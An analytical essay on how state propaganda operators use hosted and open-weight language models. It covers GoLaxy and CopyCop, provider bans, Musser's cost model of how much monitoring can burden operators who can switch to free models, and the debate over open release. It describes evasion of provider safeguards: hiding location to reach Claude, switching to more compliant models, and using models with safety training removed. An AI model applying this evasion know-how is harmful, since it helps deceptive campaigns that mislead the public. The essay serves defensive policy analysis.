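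Accounts differ on how GoLaxy used DeepSeek's open reasoning model. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the company created synthetic personas with tools that included the model. In their own essay, carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the researchers say only that GoLaxy's public-facing platform works with it. That platform is not necessarily the system behind the company's fake accounts.

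*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes GoLaxy as part of a large Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion for government offices. Its customers include hospitals, courts and tax bureaus. Firms in this industry now build DeepSeek's models into their products, which helps make up for a shortage of staff who write foreign languages well. GoLaxy was experimenting with systems that post and react automatically, but its known fake accounts were at an early stage, and most of the industry's systems still depended on people.

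None of these accounts describes GoLaxy leaving a service with safeguards. It had little reason to use one, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve China and DeepSeek's models are free to download. Open-weight models may therefore matter most to operators who would never have been OpenAI's or Anthropic's customers. Some people use both hosted and local models, like the Chinese police user who edited reports in ChatGPT and described colleagues running models locally.

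### Why many operators stay

Olejnik expected serious operators to avoid hosted models because a provider can expose them. He wrote in 2025 that nobody had confirmed a state running a significant operation on a hosted model. That is no longer true, because Anthropic has linked the radio operation in the Central African Republic to the Russian state. The Iranian propagandists Anthropic banned had disguised their location to reach Claude, although they could have downloaded an open-weight model for free. OpenAI was still finding groups of ChatGPT users in China in June 2026.

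One likely reason is quality. A small model may be good enough to write a 300-character comment in English, but these operators wanted more than that. The Turkish company that targeted Malaysian voters used Anthropic's coding tool to build dashboards for its fake accounts, and the Iranians worked in six languages, including Urdu and Malay.

Convenience and habit probably matter too. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, recalls that analysts in 2018 predicted a wave of Russian deepfakes. Deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations for years, and AI-generated images became common in disinformation only after simple tools appeared. Some propaganda offices may not want to save labour, if their budgets depend on how many people they employ.

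The published cases can't show what share of operators stay on hosted models, because providers see only the ones who do. Researchers learned about CopyCop's models partly from its sloppy articles and Dougan's television interview. A more discreet operator with a local model might leave no such evidence.

An operator can also switch to a more compliant hosted model. In the NATO centre's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced misinformation almost as often as the open model with its safety training removed. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia expect skilled operators to combine several models and pick the most compliant one for each task.

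### What a usable post costs

Musser's paper gives a way to estimate how much a provider's monitoring can cost an operator who could switch to an open-weight model. The estimate covers only the cost of writing short posts.

Suppose a worker earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts an hour, so each post costs *w/L*. With a model, the worker reads drafts instead, and gets through them α times as fast as writing. Each draft also costs *c* dollars to generate, and only a share *p* of the drafts is usable. The cost of a usable post is then

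(w/(αL) + c) / p

The division by *p* is there because the operator also pays for the drafts the worker throws away.

If a worker earns $6 an hour and writes 20 posts in that time, each post costs 30 cents. The same worker can review 100 model-generated drafts an hour, which costs 6 cents a draft, and generating each draft costs another cent. If seven in eight drafts from a hosted model are usable, a usable post costs 7/0.875 = 8 cents. If only seven in ten drafts from a somewhat worse open-weight model are usable, a usable post costs 7/0.7 = 10 cents.

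| Method | Cost per usable post | Cost of ten million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Workers write everything | 30 cents | $3 million |
| Open-weight model, workers review | 10 cents | $1 million |
| Hosted model without monitoring, workers review | 8 cents | $800,000 |

Ten million posts is a realistic number for a state. Musser estimated from data Twitter released that two groups of accounts, one linked to Serbia and the other to Saudi Arabia, had each posted about 17 million times by December 2021.

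He ran the cost model with thousands of random inputs instead of single values. A language model that produced usable text 75% of the time saved an average of $3 million over ten million posts, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. A language model became cheaper than human writers once about a quarter of its drafts were usable.

### How a free alternative limits the cost of monitoring

Suppose the provider of the hosted model bans accounts it catches, and the operator needs an hour of work, worth $6, to regain access after each ban. If the provider catches one draft in 1,000, bans add 0.6 cents to the average cost of a draft. A usable post then costs about 8.7 cents, and the hosted model is still the cheapest choice.

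If the provider catches about one draft in 340, the operator's cost reaches 10 cents a post, and the operator may as well use the open-weight model. Catching more drafts adds no further cost, because the operator will already have switched. Monitoring can therefore add at most 2 cents a post, or $200,000 over the campaign.

Without the open-weight model, the operator's only alternative would be human writing at 30 cents a post. The provider could then impose costs of up to 22 cents a post, or $2.2 million in total, but would have to catch about one draft in 31 to reach that maximum. The free open-weight model lowers the maximum cost that monitoring can impose on the operator by more than 90%.

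Musser's figures support the same conclusion but are not entirely consistent. For a hosted model with 75% usable drafts and an open one with 70%, he puts the maximum cost at $740,000 over ten million posts, but his equation gives only about $100,000 with his average inputs. Elsewhere he estimates less than $250,000 for an open model that performs 90% as well as the hosted one, which fits the equation.

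A harsher penalty doesn't raise this limit. If a new account required another person's passport and cost $60 instead of $6, the provider could make the operator leave by catching only one draft in 3,400, but the operator would still lose no more than 2 cents a post.

Small operators have a better reason to stay with hosted models, because running their own takes money and effort at the start. In one of Musser's examples, an operator spends $600 adapting an open model to match a hosted one whose provider catches one draft in 1,000. The operator recovers that money only after about 130,000 posts. The Kenyan operator who requested tweets in batches of 50 would have needed 2,600 batches to reach that number.

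### What has changed since 2023

The price of generating text has probably changed the most, but this change matters the least because the price was already low. At OpenAI's 2023 price for GPT-4, a short post cost about a quarter of a cent to generate, far less than paying someone to review it.

The quality of the open model matters more. Olejnik got usable personas from small models without extra training, and in 2025 developers released much larger open-weight models for those with the hardware to run them. If an open model produced usable drafts as often as the hosted one, the 2-cent gap in the example would disappear, and even mild monitoring of the hosted model would make the open one cheaper.

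Some operators may also no longer need human reviewers. Olejnik replaced them with a second model, and the Bangladeshi operator whom Anthropic banned ran his fake news operation with little human oversight. If automatic checking cost nothing and worked as well as a person, each post in the example would cost about 1.1 cents with the hosted model and 1.4 cents with the open one. The most that monitoring could add to an operator's costs would then fall to roughly $30,000 for ten million posts.

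Other inputs were uncertain from the start. Musser took wages and writing speeds from a few reports about Russian troll farms, and based review speed on studies of programmers using AI code completion. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly propagandists review AI output.

The model's most serious weakness for judging safeguards today is how it treats bans. It counts a ban as about an hour of lost work, but after OpenAI banned the A2Z operators, their social media accounts went silent for more than two months. Musser acknowledges that maintaining fake accounts can cost more than writing the posts. An operator who foresaw such a disruption would avoid it by switching to an open model early, so bans do the most harm to operators who think they won't be caught.

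### What safeguards still achieve

On these figures, a provider can't expect monitoring to make AI too expensive for a large operation. Monitoring can make the operation's work slower and somewhat worse, and even a temporary silence like A2Z's is valuable if it lasts through an election.

The more lasting benefit is intelligence about the operators who keep using hosted models. These operators often reveal their plans, personas and employers, whereas investigators could only infer which model CopyCop ran on its private servers.

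Stricter checks by providers will drive away some of the operators from whom investigators learn the most, but a provider can't knowingly write propaganda for someone just to keep watching them. A reasonable policy is to refuse plainly deceptive requests, keep access fairly easy for ordinary work, and spend more on investigation than on barriers that a determined operator can avoid by downloading an open-weight model.

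### The dispute over releasing open-weight models

Supporters of open release can point to Olejnik's own study. He chose a local model as judge partly because anyone can inspect it and repeat the test on the same version, whereas companies withdraw hosted models. A newsroom can also use a local model on confidential documents without sending them to a provider, and dissidents can use one without having to prove their identity.

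Supporters of open release can add that propaganda is a poor reason to hold back the next model. Capable models are already on many people's computers, nobody can recall them, and the text seldom limits an operation's reach. This argument is convincing for one more small model but less so for open release as a whole, because few operators could have built a substitute. Musser estimated that if only OpenAI's models had existed, training a rival for $4.6 million would have paid off only for someone planning about 310 million posts.

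Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia argue that models without safety training could also help Western governments run influence campaigns. Anyone who objects to covert persuasion in principle will see that as another harm.

Developers who release open-weight models can train them to refuse unsafe requests, but others can remove that training. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 collections of model files whose safety behaviour somebody had altered. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and the altered ones complied far more often. An operator doesn't need the skill to alter a model, because somebody else has already done it. Developers should test a version with the refusals removed before they decide whether to release a model. A watermark that survived such changes would also help, but in 2023 Musser considered it an open question whether anyone could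 make one.

Websites that distribute model files could remove models advertised for deception. They would have more trouble with models that merely refuse fewer requests, because novelists and researchers want those too. Removal also wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can see the requests, so they can use the same classifiers, investigations and identity checks as OpenAI or Anthropic. An operator who can't afford the hardware for one of the largest open models will probably have to pay such a company to run it. These safeguards would do little against CopyCop if the GRU is indeed paying for its servers.
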